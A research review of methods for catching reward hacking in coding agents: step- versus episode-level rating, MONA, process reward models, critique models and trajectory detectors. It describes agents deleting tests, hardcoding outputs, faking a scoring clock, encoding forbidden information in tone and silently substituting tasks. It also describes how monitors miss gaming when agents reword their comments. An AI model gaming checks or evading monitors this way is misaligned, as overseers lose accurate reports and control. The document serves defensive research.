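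The team then trained another version in which the monitor reduced the reward for flagged runs. A model periodically reviewed new runs and added any new shortcuts to the monitor's list. The agent now passed the tests in 61% of runs, and almost all of those passes were clean. Its overall pass rate fell by about 8 points, but its clean pass rate rose by 20 points.

The same monitor that set the penalties also counted the shortcuts, so these figures don't measure how often the agent used shortcuts that weren't on the list. Penalising only the shortcuts a monitor detects can teach a model to hide others. An independent count, by people or by a monitor not used in training, would show whether the agent had also stopped taking unlisted shortcuts.

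## Should raters judge single steps or whole episodes?

Raters can judge each action, such as a command or file edit (step-level feedback), or give one judgement on the whole trajectory (episode-level feedback). A rater who judges steps can catch an agent editing a test when it happens, but may approve every step of a run that ends with the wrong task done. Rating steps also doesn't stop an agent from gaming a task if the final result still feeds into its reward. The evidence comes mostly from mathematics problems and experiments with models as raters, because nobody seems to have compared the two with people rating long agent runs.

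### How each judgement becomes a training signal

With episode-level feedback, training has one number to spread over all the steps. In GRPO, a common training algorithm, an agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets a score relative to the group:

score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

Suppose an agent tries the leap-year task eight times. In two runs it hardcodes the date and passes both tests (reward 1), and in six it fails and admits it (reward 0). The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each gamed run scores +1.73 and each honest failure scores −0.58. GRPO gives every step the score of its run, so opening the parser file counts as good in two runs and bad in six, although it is the same harmless step.

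*SALT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) corrects this by comparing the runs. When several runs take the same action in the same situation with the same result, the method averages their scores for that step. A step that occurs in only some runs keeps the score of those runs. Opening the parser now scores 0, because all eight runs do it. The hardcoded line occurs only in the gamed runs, so it keeps its +1.73. The method finds the step that made the difference, but rewards it because all of its information comes from the tests.

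A step's score can instead come from a judgement of the step itself. Developers often use these judgements to train a process reward model, which predicts whether the steps so far are correct. An outcome reward model also scores each step, but it is trained on whether the run ended well. Scoring individual steps therefore doesn't require ignoring outcomes.

### Process and outcome feedback on mathematics

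Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison, using primary-school word problems, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model in several ways and measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among correct answers, how often people found a mistake in the reasoning.

| Training | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning behind a correct answer |
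|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of solutions written by people | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Rewarding final answers produced almost as many correct answers as imitating human solutions and needed far less labelling, but the reasoning was worse. One solution stated that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right total. A reward model also improved the results in the lower rows by helping to choose among 96 attempts at each problem.

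To train the process reward model, raters compared each solution with a reference and marked the first step with a major mistake. Steps before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. Raters could therefore label every step of a solution with one mark, and 1,560 solutions yielded 9,856 step labels.

The outcome reward model was nearly as useful. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. It had apparently learned to check the reasoning, perhaps because that was easier than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a correct answer. When a coding agent deletes a failing test, however, the wrong step makes a pass more likely, and an outcome reward model could learn to score that step highly.

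Lightman and colleagues (2023) applied step labels to harder competition problems. They collected about 800,000 human labels, and their model solved 78% of test questions, substantially more than a model trained on outcomes, according to *FindTheFlaws* (2025). It is unclear whether this carries over to medicine, law or biology, where mistakes are less clear-cut.

Much of the later work replaced human raters with automated labelling. One method described in *PRO-Step* (2026) has a model finish a solution many times from a given step and counts how often the answer is right. Another has the reward model write out its reasons before it labels a step. Both kinds of research have mostly been limited to formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct. Even there, *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that process reward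 models typically fail to generalise to problems harder than the standard ones.

Agents' actions have no such clear test of correctness. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), developers have to estimate an action's value from how the run turns out, so judging steps still depends on the outcome. A learned judge of steps is also as open to gaming as a learned judge of results. *VeriGate* (2026) cites cases in which models trained on the scores of process reward models exploited quirks in the reward models without reasoning any better.

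### Rewarding a step without its consequences

Suppose a rater sees the leap-year agent delete the 2024 test and takes off 0.2 points. Passing at the end earns 1 point, and an honest failure earns 0. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards over the rest of the run, so the gamed run earns 0.8 and training favours the deletion despite the rater's objection. If raters noticed only half of such deletions, the penalty would have to exceed 2 points before an honest failure scored higher on average.

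Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the later reward from this sum. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, and it works in four stages:

1. The agent takes a step.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or a model, looks at the situation and the step and predicts how much it will help with the task. The overseer doesn't see what the agent does next or how the run ends.
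3. The prediction, called the approval, is added to any immediate reward for the step.
4. Training adjusts the agent to raise this total for the current step only.

At step i of a run with T steps, the two methods therefore maximise different quantities:

ordinary reinforcement learning: r(i) + r(i+1) + … + r(T)

MONA: immediate reward(i) + approval(i)

Deleting the test now earns −0.2 and leaving it alone earns 0, regardless of later test results. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, because an overseer will approve of sensible preparation. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the overseer's predictions are perfect. If the predictions instead describe how well an expert would do from that point, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

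MONA is meant for *multi-step* gaming, which takes at least two steps, none of them enough alone. It doesn't prevent single-step gaming, and Farquhar and colleagues give the example of code that hardcodes the expected outputs. Catching a hardcoded leap day still depends on the rater recognising the line. The agent also still has an incentive to make each step look good to the overseer.

### What the MONA experiments found

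In the first of three experiments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote code. A language model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The code's reward depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all expected the same output, and code that did little more than pass them. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on separate tests it hadn't written. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward but did better on the separate tests. This held across ten training runs of each method.

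Both agents received the same step-level feedback on their tests, so that feedback was not enough to prevent the gaming. The difference between the agents came from whether the reward for the code also reinforced the choice of tests.

In the second experiment, the agent rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, whereas cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hid the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without using nationality.

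The third was a small grid game in which the agent was meant to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in, so an agent could obstruct the camera and score twice. Agents that optimised over a long horizon learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in one block and stopped.

No humans gave feedback in these experiments. The first two also had only two steps per episode, and the coding model was prompted to perform badly at first so that it had room to improve. The experiments show how the incentive works, but not how well a tired or poorly informed rater would do as the overseer.

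How developers obtain step labels also matters. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's prediction with the outcome of a simulation in which a frozen copy of the agent finished the episode. The gaming came back because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen copy.

This is in tension with the earlier finding by Liang and colleagues that chatbots stopped misleading simulated customers when raters saw the likely outcome of a purchase. Farquhar and colleagues respond that showing raters outcomes can help against misleading single answers but allows multi-step gaming. The two results are compatible if what matters is whether the agent can influence the outcome the rater sees. The chatbots couldn't change the simulated outcomes, but a coding agent that can edit the tests has some control over the results its raters see.

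An agent trained with MONA optimises one step at a time, so it will, almost by definition, earn less reward than one that optimises the whole run. It will also miss good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37, which looked like a mistake to expert Go players but turned out to be brilliant. In January 2025 they advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time and to improve monitoring first. Agents have taken on much longer tasks since then, so that advice may need revisiting.

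### Training agents on steps, groups and whole runs

Researchers have also combined feedback at several levels. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, trained small language models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and database queries, using direct preference optimisation. They built three kinds of pairs:

- At trajectory level, a successful run by GPT-4o beat a worse run by the model.
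- At step level, the model took over from a step in the GPT-4o run, and the two continuations formed a pair.
- At group level, GPT-4o divided its runs into sub-tasks, such as fetching an apple from the fridge, and the model's attempt at each sub-task lost to GPT-4o's.

With all three kinds of pairs, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 67.3 points across the benchmarks, compared with 63.5 for an earlier method that used trajectory pairs and 63.8 for one that used step pairs. The gap between the two earlier methods is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the choice between steps and whole trajectories made no clear difference here. Removing the group pairs lowered the score the most. Part of the gain also came from presenting easy group pairs first, as the model scored about 2.5 points lower without that schedule.

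In *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (Gao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), people judged single steps by agents playing characters who had to organise and attend events. Whenever a character had to plan, act or speak, one of eight software engineers chose among three options or wrote a better one, based on whether the option was feasible, fitted what the character knew and advanced its goal. In four weeks the engineers produced 57,239 preference pairs. Training on these pairs improved the agents, mostly in the first stage, when the models imitated the chosen options.

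Each choice beat two or three alternatives, so the pairs come from about 28,000 decisions. Each engineer made roughly 3,500, or 175 per working day. That many decisions in total would cover every command in only 106 trajectories of the median HackBench length, and checking a command for gaming is harder than choosing among three short options. Two language models graded the results, and the study didn't look for gaming.

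| Source | Task | Level | Where the labels came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Word problems | Step | People, for the process reward model |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Code, loans | Step | A language model's judgement of the step |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | Household, shopping and app tasks | Step | Outcomes |
| Gao, Sun and colleagues | Household, shopping and database tasks | Run, step and group | Outcomes and GPT-4o's runs |
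| Gao, Sheng and colleagues | Social simulation | Step | People |

Outcome labels work well in these studies because the benchmarks have reliable final checks. When the agent can game the check, training on outcome labels teaches it which steps lead to successful gaming.

### The leap-year task, step by step

A rater judging single steps would probably catch a deleted test, because the command names the file and the deletion looks wrong even without knowledge of the rest of the run. A hardcoded date is similar, although the rater has to read the code written in that step. In both cases, step-level feedback also identifies exactly what training should discourage. If a rater instead rejects the whole run because of one deletion, training penalizes the useful steps too.

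An agent that copies a fix from the project's history is harder to catch, because printing the later version of the code and writing the fix can each look legitimate when judged alone.

Silent task substitution is harder still to catch this way. Suppose the agent goes through these steps:

1. It runs the parser on 29 February 2024 and sees the crash.
2. It finds the line that limits February to 28 days.
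3. It tries to change the limit and breaks another part of the program.
4. It undoes that change.
5. It makes the parser turn 29 February into 28 February.
6. It confirms that the crash has gone.
7. It reports that leap days no longer crash the program.

Undoing a change that broke something and confirming that a crash is gone are both good practice. The substitution happens in step 5, but it looks like a reasonable fix to a rater who thinks the task is to stop the crash. A rater who judges the whole episode and compares the result with the original request is more likely to notice the substitution. Such a rater is also more likely to notice gaming spread over many steps, as in BaitBench's coin-flip task.

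A rater can judge a step with the request and the earlier steps at hand, which would help with both cases. But the rater then has to reread much of the run for each judgement, so judging single steps no longer saves reading time.

### How many step flags would be right?

Single steps are quick to judge, but there are many of them. Take a run with 264 steps, the median number of commands in HackBench, one of which games the task. Suppose a rater flags the bad step 90% of the time and wrongly flags an honest step 1% of the time. The expected number of correct flags is 0.9, and the expected number of false ones is 263 × 0.01 = 2.63. About one flag in four is right:

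0.9 / (0.9 + 2.63) = 25%

The false alarm rate has a large effect on this result.

| False alarm rate per step | False flags in the gamed run | Share of flags that are right | Honest runs with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.2 | 6% | Almost all |
| 1% | 2.6 | 25% | 93% |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 77% | 23% |

The shares apply only to runs that contain gaming. If only one run in ten does, as in SWE-Marathon, and the false alarm rate is 1%, about one flag in thirty is correct.

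In training, a reward model can still learn to tell the bad step from an honest one if the false alarms are random, because over many runs the bad step loses points 90% of the time and an honest one 1% of the time. But if raters repeatedly flag the same kind of honest step, such as a justified correction to a test, the agent learns to avoid it. And if each flag deducts points, a longer honest run loses more on average than a shorter one, which could teach an agent to skip useful steps such as rerunning the tests.

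Judging groups of steps reduces the number of chances for a false alarm. If the rater divided the 264 steps into 22 groups of 12 and kept the same error rates, 81% of flags would be correct, and only 20% of honest runs would be flagged. But a group takes longer to read, and a bad step is easier to miss in it, so the error rates would probably rise. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately, but nobody has measured how large that is for people who check coding agents.

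### Do reviewers agree about single actions?

The arithmetic assumes that a step is either bad or not, but reviewers don't always agree. For *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) collected 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deploying code, and weighted the set towards difficult cases. Three reviewers sorted each action as safe, needing approval or blocked. Their agreement was moderate (kappa = 0.52).

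A language model, not a person, played all three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one called 45 safe, so part of the disagreement comes from the roles Turan assigned. The reviewers also judged risk, and a safe action can still game the task.

In the mathematics study, both human raters found faulty reasoning behind 7.9% of the correct answers from the model rewarded on final answers, and at least one rater did so behind 31.7%. So they agreed on only a quarter of the solutions that either had flagged. If they flagged equally often, their kappa was about 0.25, even though the problems were for schoolchildren. Uesato and colleagues also discarded about 20% of their training labels, because some annotators often disagreed with others or had marked the problems as ambiguous. Three engineers reached a kappa of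 0.776 when they judged whether short coding runs contained gaming, but about half of those runs did, and kappa tends to be lower when the behavior being judged is rare.

Fatigue does more harm in training than random disagreement because it biases labels towards approval. Turan assumed, rather than measured, how fatigue affects reviewers. In the simulation, a reviewer is fully reliable for a certain number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review until it reaches 20%. When the decline began after 25 reviews, the reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous actions if it reviewed every action, and 42% if it reviewed only the 64% with the highest risk scores. More review made the system less safe, but this follows directly from the assumed decline.

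If the same curve applied to a rater who labelled 264 steps in a row, reliability would reach its minimum at the 65th step and average 33% over the run. Zheng and colleagues found that the first successful gaming came a median of 76% of the way through, which would be around step 200 here. At that point the rater would miss four in five bad steps, so preference feedback would favour the gaming.

Real raters probably don't tire this fast, and they can take breaks. The best human evidence that attention fades within a task is the file-order experiment, in which reviewers missed the discount error more often when the file containing it came last. A similar experiment on agent runs would plant the same gaming command early in some trajectories and late in others, and compare how often raters flag it.

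## Which tools help a rater find gaming?

A model that writes critiques can point a rater to a fault they would have missed, and a detector can pick out the few runs worth reading in full. Both kinds of tool did well in tests, but critiques also describe faults that don't exist, and when gaming is rare, most of the runs a detector flags are honest. Most of the tests used short code or planted gaming, and few measured what people did with the tool's advice.

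### Critiques written by a model

OpenAI developed CriticGPT for the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe it as a model of the GPT-4 family that takes a question and the code written in reply, and returns comments attached to quoted lines. They trained it on preference feedback, which raised an awkward problem. A contractor who can't find the bug can't judge which critique has found it. So contractors put the bugs there themselves:

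1. A contractor edited code by ChatGPT to introduce a subtle bug.
2. They described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review.
3. They ran an existing critic on the code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.
4. The same contractor ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing what a good one should mention.
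5. A reward model learned from the rankings, and CriticGPT trained to raise its score.

Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in OpenAI's automated evaluations, probably because contractors agree less about critiques when nobody has told them where the bug is.

McAleese and colleagues compared the critics with contractors from the pool that had rated answers for ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and took about 50 minutes per example. CriticGPT still caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when asked for a critique. Contractors who didn't know where each critique came from preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on code with natural errors. McAleese and colleagues attribute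 the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, followed by gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and then the difficulty of the bugs. They expect that some people could outperform the models.

Some contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it as they liked. They often deleted comments but seldom added any, so their main contribution was removing bad ones. These human-model teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone. They caught about as many bugs as the model did by itself and invented fewer.

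There were plenty to throw out. CriticGPT described imaginary bugs and complained about trifles much more often than people did. Longer critiques catch more real bugs and invent more, so McAleese and colleagues generated 28 critiques of each piece of code and picked the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length setting × number of comments

A higher setting favours longer critiques. It is not known which setting would produce the best training data. A long critique of the leap-year parser might point out the hardcoded date and also wrongly claim that the exception for century years is a mistake. A rater who doesn't know the calendar rule could believe both comments.

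McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. When it claimed to find a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time. Because the 24% covers only answers the critic flagged, the comparison doesn't show how much a critique helps a person with any given answer. But unless false criticisms often persuaded the contractors, it does show that the critic could pick out answers worth rechecking.

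McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on short pieces of code, not on projects of several files or bugs that spread over many lines. They also assumed, but did not test, that better critiques lead to better trained models. Later researchers have given models much longer work to check, usually without a person working alongside them. In HackBench, for example, Li and colleagues had models search alone for the commands that game a task. The best model scored about 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed commands and false flags.

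*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for checking the paperwork when a court may rule against a defendant who hasn't responded. People who used it rejected more of the seriously defective cases than people who worked alone. Some relied on it too much, although they still caught most of its mistakes. Parts of the job require searching many pages of evidence for one fact, which is fairly similar to looking for one command in a trajectory.

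### How to read a detector's score

A detector usually gives each run a suspicion score, and a person reads the runs that score highest. Suppose four gamed runs of the leap-year task score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and of 20 honest runs, one scores 0.7, one scores 0.5 and 18 score below 0.3.

As with the judges of false success, AUROC is the chance that a random gamed run scores higher than a random honest one. The gamed run scores higher in 77 of the 4 × 20 = 80 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 77/80, or 0.96.

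A rater also needs to know how many gamed runs the detector finds at an acceptable false alarm rate. A 5% rate allows it to flag one of the 20 honest runs. Any threshold between 0.5 and 0.6 does this and catches three of the four gamed runs (75%). Avoiding false alarms entirely requires a threshold above 0.7, which lowers the detection rate to 50%. A detector can have an AUROC of 0.96 with both of these detection rates because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that would flag far more runs than anyone could read.

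### Detectors tested on agent runs

METR built a dataset called MALT because it had begun to use model monitors in its own evaluations and had no reliable labels to test them on. MALT contains 10,919 trajectories by 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. In 103 of the trajectories, the agent gamed the task unprompted. METR found these by following up odd scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and using models to classify runs. People then reviewed each one.

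The monitors split each trajectory into chunks, repeated the trajectory's first five messages in every chunk as a reminder of the task, and asked a model for a score from 0 to 10. The best monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96 for gaming and detected 87% of it at a 5% false alarm rate, which METR estimated was about the most its staff could handle. These numbers are rough because there were so few gamed runs. For example, the AUROC of a weaker monitor based on o4-mini could plausibly be anywhere from 0.79 to 0.89.

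The monitors also missed some blatant cases. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, instead changed the clock that the scoring program used, so that a thousand seconds looked like one. A comment in its code described a "1000× faster clock for score.py". The o4-mini monitor gave the run a score of 0 and praised its legitimate optimisations. METR thinks better prompts and newer models would fix many such failures. But a search for words like "cheating" tends to find agents that write openly about it, so natural gaming outside the dataset may be harder to detect.

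*EvilGenie* compared a model judge with two simpler checks for gaming. Agents had ten minutes to solve hard programming contest problems, with access to the test files. The researchers hid up to 30% of the tests and flagged any solution that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. They also flagged any change to the test files, and gave the model judge the problem and the final solution. People then reviewed the flagged runs.

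| Method | Agents checked | Gamed runs flagged | Flags that were gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI | 7 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Check for edited test files | Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI | 1 of 14 | 1 of 6 |
| GPT-5 as judge | Codex, Claude Code | 10 of 12 | 10 of 13 |

The counts in the first two rows come from percentages in the paper. Of the seven hidden-test flags that weren't gaming, three were for rough shortcuts that handle only some inputs, three for honest solutions that ran too slowly, and one for a missed special case. With the parser, a hidden test for 29 February 2028 would expose the hardcoded date, but one for 29 February 1900 would also flag an agent that had simply forgotten century years. The test-file check mostly caught Gemini deleting the test files after its solution had passed, apparently to tidy up.

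The judge was the most useful of the three methods here, but its task was easy because contest solutions are short. The paper cites other work in which judges did considerably worse on larger software projects. The table also can't include gaming that all three methods missed.

### What happens when the agent stops explaining itself

Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, collected 3,632 gamed runs by instructing three recent models to look for ways to pass the check without solving the task. GPT-5.4 then scored three versions of the gamed runs, along with 2,352 honest runs, for suspicion.

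| What the judge saw of the gamed runs | AUROC | Detection at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The full run | 0.97 | 82% |
| Agent's comments reworded to hide the cheating | 0.95 | 62% |
| Commands and outputs only | 0.92 | 44% |

The AUROC barely changes, while the detection rate falls by almost half. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) points out that the full version still contained the instruction to cheat, which gave the judge an easy clue, so part of that fall is unrelated to the agent's reasoning. The drop from 62% to 44% better measures what the agent's commentary adds, but it leaves out the most revealing comments, which the rewording had already removed.

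METR found that hiding the agent's reasoning made gaming little harder to detect, but it had few gamed runs with visible reasoning to compare. Its agents may also have left clearer traces in their code. Even so, a rater may not have the reasoning, which is missing from more than half of the trajectories in MALT.

In June 2026, Belenky and colleagues used the *Terminal Wrench* runs to train a detector that needs much less compute. They trained the network, which has about 14 million parameters, for 15 hours on a laptop. It maps each trajectory to a point in space, placing runs with similar labels close together, and a simple classifier uses that point to estimate whether the run is gamed. They left out every run in which the instruction to cheat was still visible, because the detector would otherwise have learned only to recognise the instruction.

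On new tasks, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.947 and caught 83% of gamed runs at a 5% false alarm rate. On the 442 runs also given to GPT-5.4, the detector caught 91% and GPT-5.4 caught 71%. The detector's estimated cost per run is about one ten-thousandth of GPT-5.4's.

However, the detector depends heavily on what the agent writes about its own work. Without that text, its detection rate fell from 83% to 9%, and a version trained without the text reached only 23%. When a model reworded the comments but not the commands in 30 gamed runs that the detector had caught, the detector missed 7 of them. In an artificial sequence designed to look honest, swapping one token raised the detector's estimated probability of gaming from 0.3% to 88%. An agent trained to avoid this detector could probably keep gaming in much the same way and change only what it writes.

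The detector may also handle long trajectories poorly, because its settings cap the input at 4,096 tokens. That is under 2% of the median HackBench trajectory if a token averages four characters. The detector gave most weight to the first fifth of a gamed run, where agents inspected the checking program. These agents were told from the start to cheat, so they probably looked for loopholes sooner than an agent that turns to gaming after an honest attempt fails.

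Some signals of gaming don't depend on the agent's prose. In BaitBench, Prasad and colleagues counted the experiments each agent marked as worth keeping and compared runs by the same model on the same kind of task. Agents that gamed the task kept more experiments, and the count alone gave an AUROC of 0.76. That is weak, but an agent can't lower the count just by choosing its words more carefully.

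### What is a flag worth?

Suppose 2% of runs are gamed, and a detector catches 82% of them with a 5% false alarm rate. Of 1,000 runs:

- 20 are gamed, and the detector flags about 16 of them;
- 980 are honest, and it flags 49 of those.

That makes about 65 flags, of which 16 are right, or one in four. In general, if g is the share of runs that are gamed, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate,

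share of flags that are right = d × g / (d × g + f × (1 − g))

| Gamed runs | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 5% | 25% |
| 2% | 44% | 5% | 15% |
| 2% | 82% | 1% | 63% |
| 10% | 82% | 5% | 65% |

*EvilGenie* reports a similar real case, in which METR found 18 gamed runs among 789 by GPT-5. A monitor caught 15 of the gamed runs, missing 16.7%, and wrongly flagged about 35 of the other runs (4.6%), so about three in ten of its flags were correct.

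A detector whose flags are wrong three times out of four is still good for choosing which runs to read, though its flags are poor grounds for accusing an agent. A rater who picked runs at random would read 50 on average to find one gamed run, which would take about 615 hours at 12.3 hours for a run of the median HackBench length. With the detector, the rater would read four flagged runs, or about 49 hours. That is still a long time for one case, so it helps if the tool also names the suspicious commands.

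Lowering the false alarm rate helps most when gaming is rare, but it usually means detecting less of it. When Deshpande and colleagues tested models on single trajectories, Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms but missed a large share of the gaming.

Requiring two detectors to agree can also make flags more reliable. If the second had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 85% of the runs that both flagged would be gamed. But real detectors' judgements overlap. Deshpande and colleagues found that their three best models gave the same verdict on 91% of trajectories. Belenky and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's judgements weakened slightly when they removed the actions their own detector relied on most, so the two detectors seem to use some of the same evidence.

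### Gaming that the detector has never seen

Researchers can only measure detection of gaming they already know about. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds two opportunities to cheat, a hidden solution and readable tests, to a set of 89 terminal tasks and records which agents use them. False alarms are unlikely because the location of each opportunity is known, but the method detects only these two kinds of cheating, so an agent that cheated in another way would look honest.

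Several other results have a similar limit. Belenky and colleagues tested their detector on new tasks, but only on gaming by the same three models under the same kind of instruction.

Some evidence suggests that training on planted faults helps a model find natural ones. CriticGPT learned mostly from bugs that contractors had inserted, and it also did well on natural bugs, though these were easier than average because people had already found them. Deshpande and colleagues, however, found that models handle some kinds of gaming much worse than others. When a model flagged a run, it usually named the right type of gaming if the trick was mechanical, such as an edited test, but did so far less often if recognising the trick required understanding what the user wanted. A detector's success on deleted tests may therefore be a poor predictor of its success on silent task substitution.

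Small comparisons with human labels can't establish how accurate a model judge is. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) used a model judge to check 3,810 runs that had passed their tests. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs, and the judge matched them on all 31 where they agreed. A judge that is right only 91% of the time would match all 31 about once in 20 attempts. The comparison also leaves out the eight runs on which the researchers disagreed, which are probably the hard ones.

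### Will the rater just believe the tool?

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how people use a model that is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In their first study, 192 people answered difficult questions outside their expertise with help from a version of GPT-4 that got 75% right on its own. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This didn't improve overall accuracy, but it did improve accuracy when the model was wrong.

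In the second study, people checked long answers from the model by searching the web, and half also received the model's advice on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, after their research. The redesigned trace interface for web agents had a similar effect on confidence.

Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, and approving or rejecting an agent's run is such a task. Among the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone, there was no clear effect either way.

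The CriticGPT contractors often deleted its comments, so they weren't simply deferring to it. They may have found it easier to reject comments because each one quoted a line of code that they could check. A rater could also check a tool's claim that a particular line of the parser returns a fixed date. They could enter 29 February 2028 and see the error within a minute. A suspicion score of 0.9 gives them nothing to test, so they can only trust it or read the whole run.

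Models can also defer to users. Deshpande and colleagues noticed that models often judged a gamed run to be honest because the user in the trajectory had accepted the work, or because the agent had been open about its shortcut. If a developer gives a model the user's replies and the user relies on the model's verdict, each may take the other's approval as evidence. Withholding those replies from the model would prevent this, but it would also remove complaints that might have pointed to real gaming.

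## Can rare deep audits correct cheap feedback?

A developer can give every run a quick rating, audit a few in depth, and change the reward when an audit finds gaming. In experiments with small models, auditing a fifth to a third of the passing answers removed nearly all gaming, provided the developer chose those answers well and penalised what the audits found. But the auditor in those experiments was a reliable program. Nobody seems to have published a version with people as auditors, and the mistakes people make in long audits suggest human auditors would have to check many more runs.

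### When gaming stops paying

Suppose an approved run earns 1, a rejected run earns 0 and a run caught gaming earns −c. Four probabilities then decide whether gaming pays:

- p, the chance that raters approve honest work;
- d, the chance that the ordinary rating catches gaming;
- q, the chance that the developer audits a run;
- h, the chance that an audit of a gamed run catches the gaming.

Gaming escapes only if the ordinary rating misses it (probability 1 − d) and no audit catches it (probability 1 − qh). The chance that something catches it is therefore

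D = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − qh)

A gamed run earns 1 with probability 1 − D and −c with probability D, an average of 1 − D(1 + c). An honest run earns p on average, so gaming pays as long as

1 − D(1 + c) > p

Suppose an agent working honestly fixes the leap-year parser 40% of the time and otherwise admits failure, so p is 0.4. Raters catch 10% of gamed runs, and an audit catches 90%. Without audits or penalties, a gamed run earns 0.9 on average, more than twice as much as an honest one.

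| Penalty c | Share of gaming that must be caught | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 62% |
| 1 | 30% | 25% |
| 2 | 20% | 12% |

The penalty makes a large difference because the developer can raise it freely. Paired ratings can't be adjusted this way, because each comparison counts equally however harmful the gaming is.

The table assumes that a rater who catches gaming triggers the same penalty as an audit. If raters can only reject the run and only an audit can trigger the penalty, the audit rate has to be 31% when c is 1 and 21% when c is 2.

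The answer also depends on how hard the task is. If the agent can fix the parser only 10% of the time, a penalty of 1 requires auditing 43% of runs instead of 25%. If it succeeds 80% of the time, the raters' 10% detection rate is enough without audits.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces this reasoning to a 1968 paper on crime by the economist Gary Becker, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of detection and the severity of the punishment. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" only to mean that the training signal makes a behaviour more likely, so an agent in training need not make such a calculation.

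### Why more cheap feedback is no substitute

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that a cheap check's mistakes can't be detected from the training record alone. Suppose that in one case every answer the check accepts is right, and in another some accepted answers are wrong. The check gives the same rewards in both, so the agent learns the same things and the training record is identical. No method that relies only on that record can tell the two cases apart, or guarantee fewer wrong answers without risking the loss of right ones.

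In the leap-year task, a person who knows that 2028 is also a leap year brings in information that the two tests lack.

Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The automatic check looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so a model that copied the hint would pass. After 20 rounds of training on this check, the model passed it on 99.4% of test prompts but answered only 2.2% correctly.

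Audits identified which accepted answers were wrong. A correction during training then made those answers less likely without slowing the rise in the acceptance rate, so probability shifted from wrong answers to correct ones. Auditing every accepted answer resulted in 97.2% of test answers being correct, and auditing a quarter of them resulted in 95.2%.

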